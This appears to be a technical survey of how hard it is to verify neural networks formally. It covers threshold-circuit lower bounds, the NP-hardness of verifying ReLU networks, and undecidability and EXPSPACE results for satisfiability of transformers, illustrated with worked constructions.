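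| Threshold gates, constant depth, only slightly more than n wires | satisfiability in time 2^(n − n^δ) |
| Threshold gates, depth two, fewer than about n² gates | exact count, faster than trying all inputs |
| Threshold gates, depth two, fewer than about n^2.5 gates | estimate of the accepted fraction in time 2^(n − n^δ) |
| Threshold gates, depth three, any polynomial size | nothing significantly faster than trying all inputs |

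The first row is Williams's result, which led to a proof that NEXP has no such circuits even of somewhat more than polynomial size. Williams also found a way to evaluate a depth-two threshold circuit on all 2ⁿ inputs in polynomial time per input, even if the circuit has 2^(n/24) gates, so that running it on a single input in the ordinary way takes far longer. This did not immediately yield a lower bound, because the theorems then available required an OR of many circuits from the class to be equivalent to another circuit in the class, and nobody knew how to turn an OR of depth-two threshold circuits into a single such circuit. Later work by Chen and Williams and by Bathie and Williams avoided this problem. To prove a lower bound, it is now enough to estimate how often the XOR of two such circuits outputs 1.

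Chen, Tal and Wang did this in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (March 2026) for circuits with up to n^(2.5−ε) gates, where ε is any positive constant. They concluded that some function in E^NP needs more gates than that at depth two. The previous best lower bound, n^(2−ε), was a decade old.

Their algorithm leaves a small set of inputs free and groups the 2ⁿ cases by the values of all the others. Within a group, most threshold gates already have a fixed output. For example, if ten of a majority gate's 10,000 inputs are free, they can change its output only when the other 9,990 are almost evenly split, which happens about 8 percent of the time. In most groups, only about n^(2−ε/2) gates remain undecided, few enough for the older method, which replaces the top of the circuit with a low-degree polynomial. However, nearly 2ⁿ groups leave nearly 2ⁿ different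 small circuits. Chen and colleagues showed that about n^(10 log n) polynomials cover all of them, so the algorithm can do the slow computation once for each polynomial and then look up the answers.

The algorithm skips groups in which too many gates stay undecided. These groups are a small fraction of the total, so the estimate is still good, but the algorithm would miss a fault that occurs only in a skipped group. This is harmless in the lower-bound proof, because theorists can rewrite the SAT formula so that every wrong assignment violates a sizeable share of the clauses. No comparable rewriting is available for a trained network that fails on a few inputs. The 2016 algorithms for circuits of up to about n² gates count accepted inputs exactly, so they could in principle serve as verifiers.

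*Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR* (Nag, 2026) applies the same framework to wires, which correspond to non-zero weights in a neural network. It shows that for some problem in E^NP, depth-two threshold circuits need n³ wires, up to logarithmic factors, even to be right on slightly more than half of all inputs. Oded Goldreich complained that the first version was extremely hard to read and did not properly credit Chen and colleagues. Nag then rewrote it and had a computer check one of its main theorems, taking nine published results as given.

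Bounds for circuits of unlimited depth are even weaker. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's November 2026 paper on matrix multiplication also contains a lower bound for deciding whether all items on a list are different. The bound is n times a power of log n, whereas all earlier Boolean-circuit bounds for problems of this kind were linear. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the step from OpenAI's algebraic model to ordinary Boolean circuits.

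In slides from April 2026, Chen and colleagues describe whether TC0 contains NEXP as a big open problem, and add that the question is open even for E^NP. It appears to have remained open through the autumn, when AI systems settled many other questions in the field. The November proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, and Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity that it does not imply the corresponding separation for Boolean circuits. Fortnow considers P versus NP far out of reach for both people and machines, while Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

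### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 3-SAT (SAT with three literals per clause) in 1999, and it was refuted in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic take time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) on formulas with n variables. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis had ruled out, but it grows faster than n^c for any c < 1, such as n^0.99.

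Two related hypotheses have not been refuted, and both apply to networks with one hidden layer. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, holds that no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. A depth-two threshold circuit can represent a formula clause by clause, so under this hypothesis analysing the circuit takes nearly exponential time in its size in the worst case. The other hypothesis holds that no algorithm solves SAT on formulas with n variables and clauses of any length in time 2^((1−ε)n) times a polynomial in the number of clauses. If it is true, a verifier for depth-two threshold circuits cannot reduce the exponent from n to 0.99n, but it could still reduce it to n − n^δ, which is enough for Williams's method.

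The new algorithms do not break the barrier at TC0, because their running time depends on the number of variables in a formula, and translating a circuit into a 3-SAT formula takes roughly one variable per gate. A circuit with n inputs and n² gates becomes a formula with more than n² variables, on which the new algorithms are far slower than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. The translation helps only for circuits with barely more gates than inputs. Wu and Wang applied it to such circuits to show that some problem in E^NP requires, at infinitely many input lengths m, at least a constant times m·√(log m)/log log m gates of the types AND, OR and two-input XOR. For a million inputs, this bound is about 1.03 million gates times the constant.

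*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) extends the speed-up from 3-SAT to every guess-and-check computation. Searching for an input on which a network fails is such a computation, but the saving is relative to the time one check takes, so trying all the inputs is again quicker for a network with many more weights than input bits.

The speed-up also appears only on very large inputs. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type give no speed-up on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits.

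### Better tools for AC0, and what they miss

Theorists know much more about circuits without threshold gates. Williams cites an algorithm by Impagliazzo, Matthews and Paturi that decides satisfiability for AC0 circuits with s gates and depth d in time 2^(n − n/(log s)^(O(d))). The algorithm is exact, so it would find even a single violating input. It applies in principle to constant-precision transformers, which lie in AC0, but its speedup over brute force shrinks quickly as depth grows. If the O(d) exponent were 10 and the circuit had a billion gates, the input would need about 600 trillion bits for the algorithm to halve the brute-force running time.

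Two other tools give approximate answers. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that any AC0 function can be approximated, on average over all inputs, by a polynomial whose degree is log s raised to a power that depends on the depth. Nisan also constructed pseudorandom generators for AC0, which stretch a short random seed into n bits. An AC0 circuit accepts these strings at almost the same rate as random ones. An algorithm can therefore estimate the fraction of inputs that a circuit accepts by running the circuit on the generator's output for every seed, which takes far fewer than 2ⁿ runs and requires no random sampling.

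All of these estimates have an additive error of, say, 0.001, so they cannot detect very rare failures. Suppose a violation detector outputs 1 on exactly one setting of 300 bits. The zero polynomial approximates it almost perfectly, and an estimate of 0 ± 0.001 is correct both for this detector and for one that never outputs 1. Telling them apart would require an error smaller than 2⁻³⁰⁰, and at that accuracy the seeds are so long that trying them all takes at least as long as trying every input. Satisfiability is NP-complete for AC0 too, so no approximation theorem can make exact verification easy in general unless P = NP.

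### Pseudorandom functions in TC0

The approximate tools for AC0 do not carry over to TC0, and one reason comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom function family is a set of easily computed functions, one for each secret key. Nobody who sees only inputs and outputs can feasibly distinguish a randomly chosen member from a function whose every output was decided by a coin toss. AC0 contains no strong pseudorandom families, because the low-degree polynomials of Linial, Mansour and Nisan make its functions distinguishable from random ones. Naor and Reingold constructed a family in TC0 whose security follows from standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring large numbers. Williams credits Plaku with the observation that three layers are enough to compute these functions if the circuit may be somewhat larger than polynomial. The circuit has AND gates at the bottom, threshold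 gates in the middle and an OR gate on top.

If the assumptions hold, it may be impossible to learn anything useful about how a TC0 network computes its answers from its inputs and outputs, and finding faults in such a network can be infeasible.

The same functions explain why lower bounds against TC0 are so hard to prove. Razborov and Rudich observed in the 1990s that most known lower-bound proofs are "natural", meaning that they identify a property that many functions have, that no function with small circuits has, and that an algorithm can check reasonably quickly from the table of all outputs. Such a property would also distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, so if TC0 contains strong enough pseudorandom functions, no natural proof can show that a problem lies outside it. Williams's method may avoid this barrier because its algorithms read the circuit itself and not just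 a table of outputs. A verifier with access to a network's weights has the same advantage, but satisfiability is NP-complete even when the whole circuit is given.

The cryptographic assumptions are less secure than they were a year ago. In the post of 25 November quoted above, Aaronson reports being "virtually certain" that AI laboratories hold unpublished results that break currently used cryptosystems, but he is much less sure what those results are. An efficient factoring algorithm would refute one of the assumptions behind Naor and Reingold's construction. TC0 could still have pseudorandom functions, because researchers have also built candidates from lattice problems.

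## Hardness proofs for verifying feedforward networks

A ReLU network accepts real numbers, so a verifier cannot try every input even in principle, and the theorems on threshold circuits do not directly apply. The complexity is the same, however. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a fault, meaning an allowed input that leads to a bad output, is NP-complete even with one hidden layer. In the proofs, one set of linear inequalities defines the allowed inputs and another defines the bad outputs. Katz and colleagues stated NP-completeness in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the result but found and repaired errors in both halves of the proof.

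### Guessing which units are on

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. But the length of an NP certificate must be polynomial in the size of the problem, and they gave no bound on how many digits a counterexample might need.

Sälzer and Lange instead guess one bit per ReLU unit for whether the unit is on or off. Each bit selects one of the two cases in Bollig's translation, so all the conditions are linear. Together with the specification, they form a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. Any solution contains a bad input. Conversely, if a bad input exists, the guess that matches each unit's state on that input gives a program with a solution.

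This argument gives the missing bound on digits. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose numbers have only polynomially many digits. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) concludes from this that every faulty network has a reasonably short bad input. The argument also gives an algorithm that solves one linear program for each on/off pattern of the ReLU units. A network with k units has at most 2ᵏ patterns, so the algorithm takes polynomial time if k is bounded.

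### A formula in eight units

The proof of hardness turns a 3-SAT formula into a network that has a fault exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Take the formula (x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂ OR NOT x₃). The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and NOT x becomes 1 − x. A clause is false when its three terms add up to 0, so a unit that computes max(0, 1 − sum) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the two clauses, these units are

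- max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

This would be enough if all inputs were 0 or 1, but they can also lie in between. If every input is ½, the terms of any clause add up to 1.5 and no clause unit detects a violation. This happens even for the unsatisfiable formula made of all eight possible clauses on three variables. The specification can't exclude such inputs, because a region defined by linear inequalities that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything between them. The network therefore has to detect fractional inputs.

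Katz and colleagues used the gadget max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1) for this, where ε is a small number. They claimed that for x between 0 and 1 its output lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, however, both terms are 0, so the input passes. An extended version of their paper repairs the gadget but not the argument for membership in NP. The gadget that Sälzer and Lange use instead is

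b(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½.

It equals −x for x < ½ and x − 1 for x ≥ ½, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, and negative in between.

The complete network computes b(x₁) + b(x₂) + b(x₃) minus the outputs of the two clause units. It has one hidden layer of eight ReLU units, two for each variable and one for each clause. The table gives its output for four inputs.

| Input | Sum of the gadgets | First clause unit | Second clause unit | Output |
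| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

When all inputs are between 0 and 1, no gadget has a positive output and the clause units can only lower the network's output. The network's output is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The specification "the output is negative for all inputs between 0 and 1" therefore fails exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a polynomial-time verifier for such networks would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The network for a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2n + m units.

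The same network illustrates the proof of membership in NP. Suppose the guess is that x₁ is at least ½, that x₂ and x₃ are at most ½, and that both clause units are off. The output is then x₁ − 1 − x₂ − x₃, and the only allowed input that makes it 0 is (1, 0, 0).

### Restrictions that leave the problem hard

Sälzer and Lange show that, for any positive numbers c and d, verification remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. With c = d = 1, the gadget becomes 1 − max(0, −x) − max(0, x), which is 0 only when x is −1 or 1, and these two values here represent false and true. Compressing a network's weights to −1, 0 and 1 therefore doesn't make the problem easy in the worst case. The problem also stays hard if no unit has more than two inputs with non-zero weights.

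Restricting the allowed inputs to a small set doesn't make verification easy either. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) starts from an NP-complete problem about graphs whose links have positive or negative weights. The problem is to decide whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the links between the groups have a positive total weight. The corresponding network has one input per node and adds up, over all links, the weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ|. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight between the groups. For other inputs, the output is a sum, with nonnegative weights, of the totals from splitting the nodes at each possible threshold, so it can be positive only if some split has a positive total.

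This network has no biases, so dividing all inputs by 1,000 divides the output by 1,000 and keeps its sign. If the output is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and adding biases can shift the origin to any chosen point. Verifying that a single output stays below a threshold is therefore coNP-hard, even for inputs within a tiny distance of one given point. Robustness specifications for images have this form.

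Complicated output specifications, on the other hand, add little difficulty. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows how to move any combination of linear conditions into the network. For example, −max(0, −a) − max(0, −b) is 0 if a and b are both at least 0, and negative otherwise, so two extra units replace an AND. The network grows only in proportion to the length of the specification. The same construction can check whether a compressed network gives the same answers as the original.

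Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, including for networks with one hidden layer. A network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast its output can change as the input changes, is also NP-hard to compute with one hidden layer, and NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor with two. However, they show that one version of the Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time for networks whose structure guarantees that they compute a convex function.

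### Proofs of faults and proofs of safety

An input that makes a network violate its specification is a short proof that the network is unsafe, but no known method gives a comparably short proof of safety for every safe network.

Ruling out faults for one on/off pattern is easy. In the eight-unit example, whenever the inputs are each between 0 and ½ and add up to at most 1, the first clause unit is on and the second is off, so the output is −x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − (1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) = −1. In general, if a linear program has no solution, some weighted sum of its inequalities gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1, and this sum is a short proof. A proof of safety by cases needs one such contradiction for every pattern, unless a single argument covers many patterns.

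Anyone who finds a fault in a network can demonstrate it in seconds by running the network on the input that triggers it. If NP and coNP differ, no proof method gives short proofs of safety for all safe networks, so a sceptic may have to trust the verifier or check a proof too long to store.

A given safe network may have a short proof even though verification is hard in the worst case. A verifier has to consider both the on and off cases only for unstable units, which are on for some allowed inputs and off for others. If it can quickly show that all but 20 units are stable, it can finish by solving about a million linear programs, however large the network is. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, describe the number of unstable units as the quantity that governs complete verifiers in practice.

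### Narrow networks and repeated blocks

The networks in the proofs so far get wider as the formula grows. In November 2026 Bournez and colleagues showed that verification is still NP-complete when no hidden layer has more than four units, as long as the network can be deep. Confirming that all allowed inputs lead to acceptable outputs is therefore coNP-complete.

Their proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine and stores its tape in two real numbers, one for each side of the machine's reading head. Each 0 on the tape becomes the base-4 digit 1, and each 1 becomes the digit 3, so the bits 101 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. To read the first bit, the network multiplies by 4, which gives 3.4375. A result between 3 and 4 means the bit is 1, and a result between 1 and 2 means it is 0. Subtracting the digit 3 leaves 0.4375, or 0.13 in base 4, which encodes the rest of the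 tape. The network needs the gap between 2 and 3 because ReLU networks compute continuous functions and cannot jump from one case to the other.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode a tape, because some of their digits are 0 or 2. A specification covers a box of inputs that includes these invalid numbers. No network can first convert them into valid codes, because every continuous function from a box to the set of valid codes is constant. The network instead uses one of its four numbers as an error flag. Once the machine reads an invalid digit, the flag becomes positive and never returns to 0. A bad output counts only if the flag is still 0.

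Bournez and colleagues also consider a fixed block of width 4 that repeatedly takes its own output as input. They ask whether any allowed starting point ever leads to a bad state. The answer depends on how the specification limits the number of repetitions.

| Limit on repetitions | Complexity |
| --- | --- |
| written in unary, so that a million takes a million symbols | NP-complete |
| written in binary, so that a million takes 20 bits | NEXPTIME-complete |
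| no limit | undecidable |

If the number of repetitions is written in unary, a verifier can write them all out as one deep network not much larger than the specification, but in binary, a short specification can require exponentially many repetitions. Such questions arise when a network controls a machine, because the network acts again at every time step.

The undecidability depends on exact real numbers. Every shift of the tape multiplies a number by 4, so any rounding error also quadruples. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 base-4 digits. On real hardware, a block that keeps four such numbers has at most 2²⁵⁶ states, so it eventually repeats a state and the question becomes decidable, though possibly not in any reasonable time. Bournez and colleagues believe that bounded-time questions are also easier for blocks that never move two points further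 apart, because such blocks can't magnify small differences. For single-pass networks, verification takes polynomial time at width 1, and the width 2 case is open.

### Smooth activations and quantised networks

Many networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), or tanh in place of ReLU. No one knows whether any algorithm can always verify these networks exactly. In the 1950s, Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm could decide every statement about the real numbers involving addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Isac and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists if and only if one exists for verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU, ln(max(0, x) + 1).

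One direction of the proof only requires rewriting. The statement y = σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid, is equivalent to y(eˣ + 1) = eˣ, which belongs to Tarski's language. The other direction requires networks to express multiplication and exponentials. For x between 0 and 1, σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x. A verification question can therefore define logarithms by combining the four functions, and logarithms give multiplication because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. This direction depends on NLReLU, so the equivalence is not established for networks with only sigmoid and tanh. Exact verification is known to be decidable for sigmoidal networks with just one hidden layer.

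Allowing a small tolerance makes the problem decidable but still NP-complete. Bournez and colleagues study a version in which a verifier must report a fault if some output comes within δ of the bad region, and must report none if all outputs stay more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. They prove this version NP-complete at width 6 for the sigmoid, tanh, GELU and most other common activation functions. The proof replaces each ReLU unit of a width-4 network with a close approximation, and the tolerance allows for the resulting error. The theorem does not cover softmax or attention.

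Quantised networks store their numbers in a few bits, so they have finitely many inputs and exact verification is always decidable. It is still hard, because the clause units above also work when the only inputs are 0 and 1. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification is a formula about strings of bits. Rounding alone can't explain this, because the problem is in NP if bad inputs are short and can be checked in polynomial time. The additional difficulty presumably comes from very compact specifications, such as short formulas about extremely long strings.

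### Networks with few inputs

The hardness proof from 3-SAT needs one input for every variable, so it does not apply to networks with a small, fixed number of inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) proves that networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs can be verified in time polynomial in the number of hidden units.

With two inputs, each hidden unit switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane. 1,000 lines cut the plane into at most 500,501 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. The network is linear in each region, so the verifier solves one linear program per region. With d inputs and n units, the number of regions grows roughly like nᵈ/d!. With five inputs and 1,000 units, there can be about 8 trillion regions. For a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 inputs, the bound is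 close to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar bound for two-level lattice networks, which take the minimum of several linear functions in each of several groups and then the maximum of the results. Any continuous function made of linear pieces can be written this way, but converting a deep network to this form can make it exponentially larger, so the conversion doesn't always make verification easy. As with ANDs and ORs, how easy a function is to verify depends on how it is written.

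With h hidden layers of at most n units each, checking every region takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. A running time such as 2ᵈ·n³ would be much better because d would not appear in the exponent of n. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. In their 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues found one for a different problem, deciding whether a single ReLU layer always maps different inputs to different outputs. Their algorithm takes (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a polynomial. They left open whether ordinary verification is also fixed-parameter tractable.

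The 2025 paper shows that it almost certainly does not. Froese and colleagues start from the problem of choosing one node of each of k colours in a graph so that all the chosen nodes are linked to each other. They give each node a whole number as its code, chosen so that no two pairs of codes have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, even if the graph has millions of nodes. Each input selects a node by being close to its code. If red nodes have the codes 1 and 2, blue nodes have 4 and 8, and the only link joins 1 and 8, then three ReLU units create a spike in the output where the red and blue inputs add up to 9. Further spikes raise the output when each input is at a valid code. The output reaches its highest conceivable value only if all the chosen nodes are linked.

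This makes verification with one hidden layer hard for W[1], a class whose hardest problems theorists do not expect to be fixed-parameter tractable. With h hidden layers, it is hard for W[h]. The class W[h] is defined by the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit of fixed depth accepts some input with exactly k ones, where no path through the circuit has more than h gates with three or more inputs. Each additional hidden layer of a ReLU network can simulate one more layer of such gates.

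Froese and colleagues also conclude that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, checking every region is essentially the best possible method. The W[h]-hardness result does not depend on that hypothesis.

The benefit of having few inputs disappears when depth is unlimited. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, because a deep network can divide a line into exponentially many pieces.

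## Hardness proofs for verifying transformers

Verifying a transformer is much harder than verifying a feedforward network, because a transformer can take input sequences of any length while a feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs. Limits on what a class of transformers can compute don't necessarily make it easy to verify. For several kinds of transformer, all in TC0, no algorithm can always decide whether there is an input that the model accepts. For another kind, which recognises only star-free languages, an algorithm exists but needs exponential memory in the worst case.

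### Checking the record of a computation

Checking a record of a computation is much easier than finding out whether a suitable record exists. Suppose someone writes down a Turing machine's tape after each step, one row per step. To check the record, we only need to compare each cell with the few cells around it in the previous row. A circuit can make all these comparisons at once, so constant depth is enough, even without threshold gates. But no algorithm can always decide whether there is a record that ends with the machine halting, because that is the halting problem.

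Sälzer and colleagues used this gap to prove that satisfiability is undecidable for transformer encoders. Their proof represents the record with tiles. A tiling system has finitely many types of tile, and lists of which pairs may stand side by side and which may stand one above the other. The tiles fill a triangle with one tile in row 1, two in row 2, and so on, which leaves enough room because a Turing machine reaches at most one new cell per step. The question is whether some triangle, of any size, obeys both lists, begins with one given tile and ends with another. Since tiles can represent the cells of a tape, no algorithm can answer this question for every tiling system.

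The transformer reads the triangle row by row as a single string. Row r has r tiles, so the tile directly below a tile in row r comes r positions later. For example, position 5 holds the second tile of row 3, and position 8 holds the tile below it. The transformer checks the string in four layers:

- Layers 1 and 2 work out the row and column of each tile. The positional encoding supplies each position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. These sums (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on) are the positions where rows end.
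- Layer 3 has three attention heads, which fetch the previous tile, the next tile and the tile below. A ReLU network then checks the pairs against the two lists.
- Layer 4 collects the results at the last position, where the model accepts if every check succeeded.

An attention head can fetch the tile at position t by giving each position j the score −|t − j|, which is highest at j = t. The transformer accepts exactly the correct triangles, so an algorithm that could decide whether it accepts any input would also solve the tiling problem.

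The largest number in this construction is about n²/2 for n tokens, so 1,000 tokens need only 19 bits. Satisfiability is therefore also undecidable for log-precision transformers, which earlier theorems place in TC0.

The two results are compatible. Containment in TC0 means that each input length has a shallow circuit, so running the model on any one input takes little computation. An algorithm can also check whether the model accepts any input of a given length by trying them all. Satisfiability is undecidable because it covers infinitely many lengths and no computable function bounds the length of the shortest accepted input. If one did, an algorithm could decide satisfiability by trying every input up to that bound.

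### Undecidability from counting alone

The tiling proof relies on a rich positional encoding and hard attention, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether softmax attention would also suffice. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it does, using a much simpler model. Their transformers have no positional encodings or masking, and every position attends equally to all positions, which makes softmax and averaging-hard attention equivalent. The model's answer depends only on how often each token occurs, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

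The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. In the transformer, the equation's unknowns are token counts. The model only has to multiply them, which it does by averaging.

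A transformer can multiply letter counts by averaging repeatedly. For example, a text with three a's, two b's and an end marker has six positions. The model first averages a number that is 1 at each a and 0 elsewhere, so every position holds 3/6, or ½. Each position then computes max(0, u − (1 − v)), where u is that average and v is 1 at each b and 0 elsewhere. The result is ½ at the two b's and 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives 1/6, which is (3 × 2)/6². Each further round multiplies the numerator by another count.

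To compare terms of different degrees, the model must divide them all by the same power of the input length. It does this by multiplying the lower-degree terms by the number of end markers, which is always 1, divided by the length. It then adds the terms and checks the sign of the sum. This sign check can also test whether a polynomial p equals zero, because when p is a whole number, 1 − p² is positive exactly when p = 0.

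Two attention layers are enough to make verifying a transformer undecidable, because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations, but one layer is not enough. These results also hold at log precision.

A short equation can have enormous solutions. For decades nobody knew whether x³ + y³ = z³ + 42 had a solution in whole numbers, until mathematicians found one in 2019 made up of three 17-digit numbers. A small transformer that tests this equation accepts the text encoding that solution, which is about 170 quadrillion tokens long. Before 2019, nobody knew whether the model accepted any input at all.

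Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also trained small softmax transformers to decide whether the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings of up to 500 tokens, the lengths used in training, and at least 94 percent on strings of 501 to 1,000 tokens. Training can thus produce approximate nonlinear counting, but the undecidability proof needs exact arithmetic at every length.

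Satisfiability is undecidable even for models that can only add and compare counts. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* for C-RASP, a relative of the programming language RASP. A C-RASP program counts the positions so far that satisfy some condition and compares sums and differences of such counts. These programs recognise exactly the same languages as transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention.

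C-RASP has no multiplication, but a program can force its input into a layout that multiplies. For 3 × 2 = 6, the layout is

`xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY`

The program checks that the y's and Y's alternate. At every y, it checks that the z's up to that point outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that the two counts are equal. Each block of z's must then be as long as the block of x's, and there is one such block for each y, so the string has 3 × 2 z's. Several such layouts, one after another, encode a system of equations. Programs with two levels of counting are enough, so the result applies to two-layer transformers.

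Other sequence models are no easier to verify in general. Bollig proves that satisfiability is undecidable for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a vector of exact numbers. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) uses a reduction from the halting problem for counter machines to prove the same for state space models, a newer family that also reads its input in order.

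### A counter in one attention step

The models in all of these proofs have either exact numbers or precision that grows with the input. Transformers with unique-hard attention and no positional encodings have neither, and each is equivalent to a finite automaton, so satisfiability is decidable. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) determined the computational complexity of deciding it in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*.

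The proofs start from Boolean RASP, or B-RASP, a small programming language with the same expressive power as these transformers. Each line computes one bit for every position of the input. A line can combine bits that earlier lines computed at the same position. It can also use attention, which finds the nearest (or the farthest) position j from position i that meets some condition, and outputs a bit that depends on the bits already computed at i and j. If no position qualifies, it outputs a default value.

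Their example is a program that accepts only strings that count from 0 to 15 in binary, such as

`0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … #1111b#`

The letters between the numbers must also be arranged so that a and c stand only next to b, and b only next to a or c.

The program first copies the four bits before each # to that #, using one attention step per bit. A single further attention step then checks the counting. From each #, it finds the nearest # to the left and compares the two numbers. Adding 1 to a binary number turns one bit from 0 to 1, turns all the bits to its right from 1 to 0, and leaves the bits to its left unchanged. With four bits, there are four ways this can happen:

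| End of the earlier number | End of the later number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0100 → 0101 |
| 01 | 10 | 0101 → 0110 |
| 011 | 100 | 0011 → 0100 |
| 0111 | 1000 | 0111 → 1000 |

The attention step outputs 1 if one of the four cases applies and the remaining bits are equal. Another step compares each letter with the nearest letter before it. The program also checks that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111. A final step looks for any # where a check failed.

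The shortest string this program accepts has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. A version with N bits needs N cases of N comparisons each, so its size grows roughly with N². But the shortest string it accepts has 2^N blocks of N + 2 symbols, which is about 34 billion symbols for N = 30.

### Inputs too long to write down

The input can be even longer if the counter can restart at 0000 after reaching 1111. Each full count is then one row of a table, and each number marks a column. An attention step that looks for the most recent # with the same number finds the same column in the previous row, so the program can check vertical as well as horizontal rules, as in the tiling proof. With N bits, a row has 2^N cells, enough to record the tape of a Turing machine with exponential memory. Deciding whether a correct table of this width exists, with any number of rows, is EXPSPACE-complete.

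A transformer can search for a matching number with an ordinary dot product. Each of the N bits adds pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) to the score, where p and q are the bit's values at the two positions. This term is 1 if the values agree and 0 if they don't, so the score reaches N only when all the bits agree. If several positions tie, the head attends to the most recent one. The whole program becomes a transformer of polynomial size, which makes satisfiability EXPSPACE-hard for unique-hard attention. The proof works even if the transformer's numbers are integers with a fixed number of bits.

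Bergsträßer and colleagues then choose a Turing machine that writes 2^n zeros on its tape and counts up in binary until they are all ones, which takes at least 2^(2^n) steps. The corresponding transformer's size is polynomial in n, but its shortest accepted input contains a row for each step, which means more than 10⁷⁷ symbols for n = 8.

Every faulty ReLU network has a reasonably short input that demonstrates the fault, but a faulty transformer may not. If a specification requires the model to reject every input, the transformer above violates it, but nobody could write down an input that proves this. In the worst case, then, proving that a transformer is faulty is as much of a problem as proving that it is safe.

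To prove the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate any transformer of this kind into a temporal-logic formula. They show that every number in the computation has at most polynomially many bits, so an algorithm can list all the vectors that could occur at each layer and describe in logic which position each head selects. The formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer, whereas the previous translation could make it doubly exponentially larger. Deciding whether a temporal-logic formula is satisfiable takes memory polynomial in its length, so the procedure takes exponential memory. Satisfiability is therefore EXPSPACE-complete. Equivalence, the question of whether two transformers accept the same strings, is also EXPSPACE-complete.

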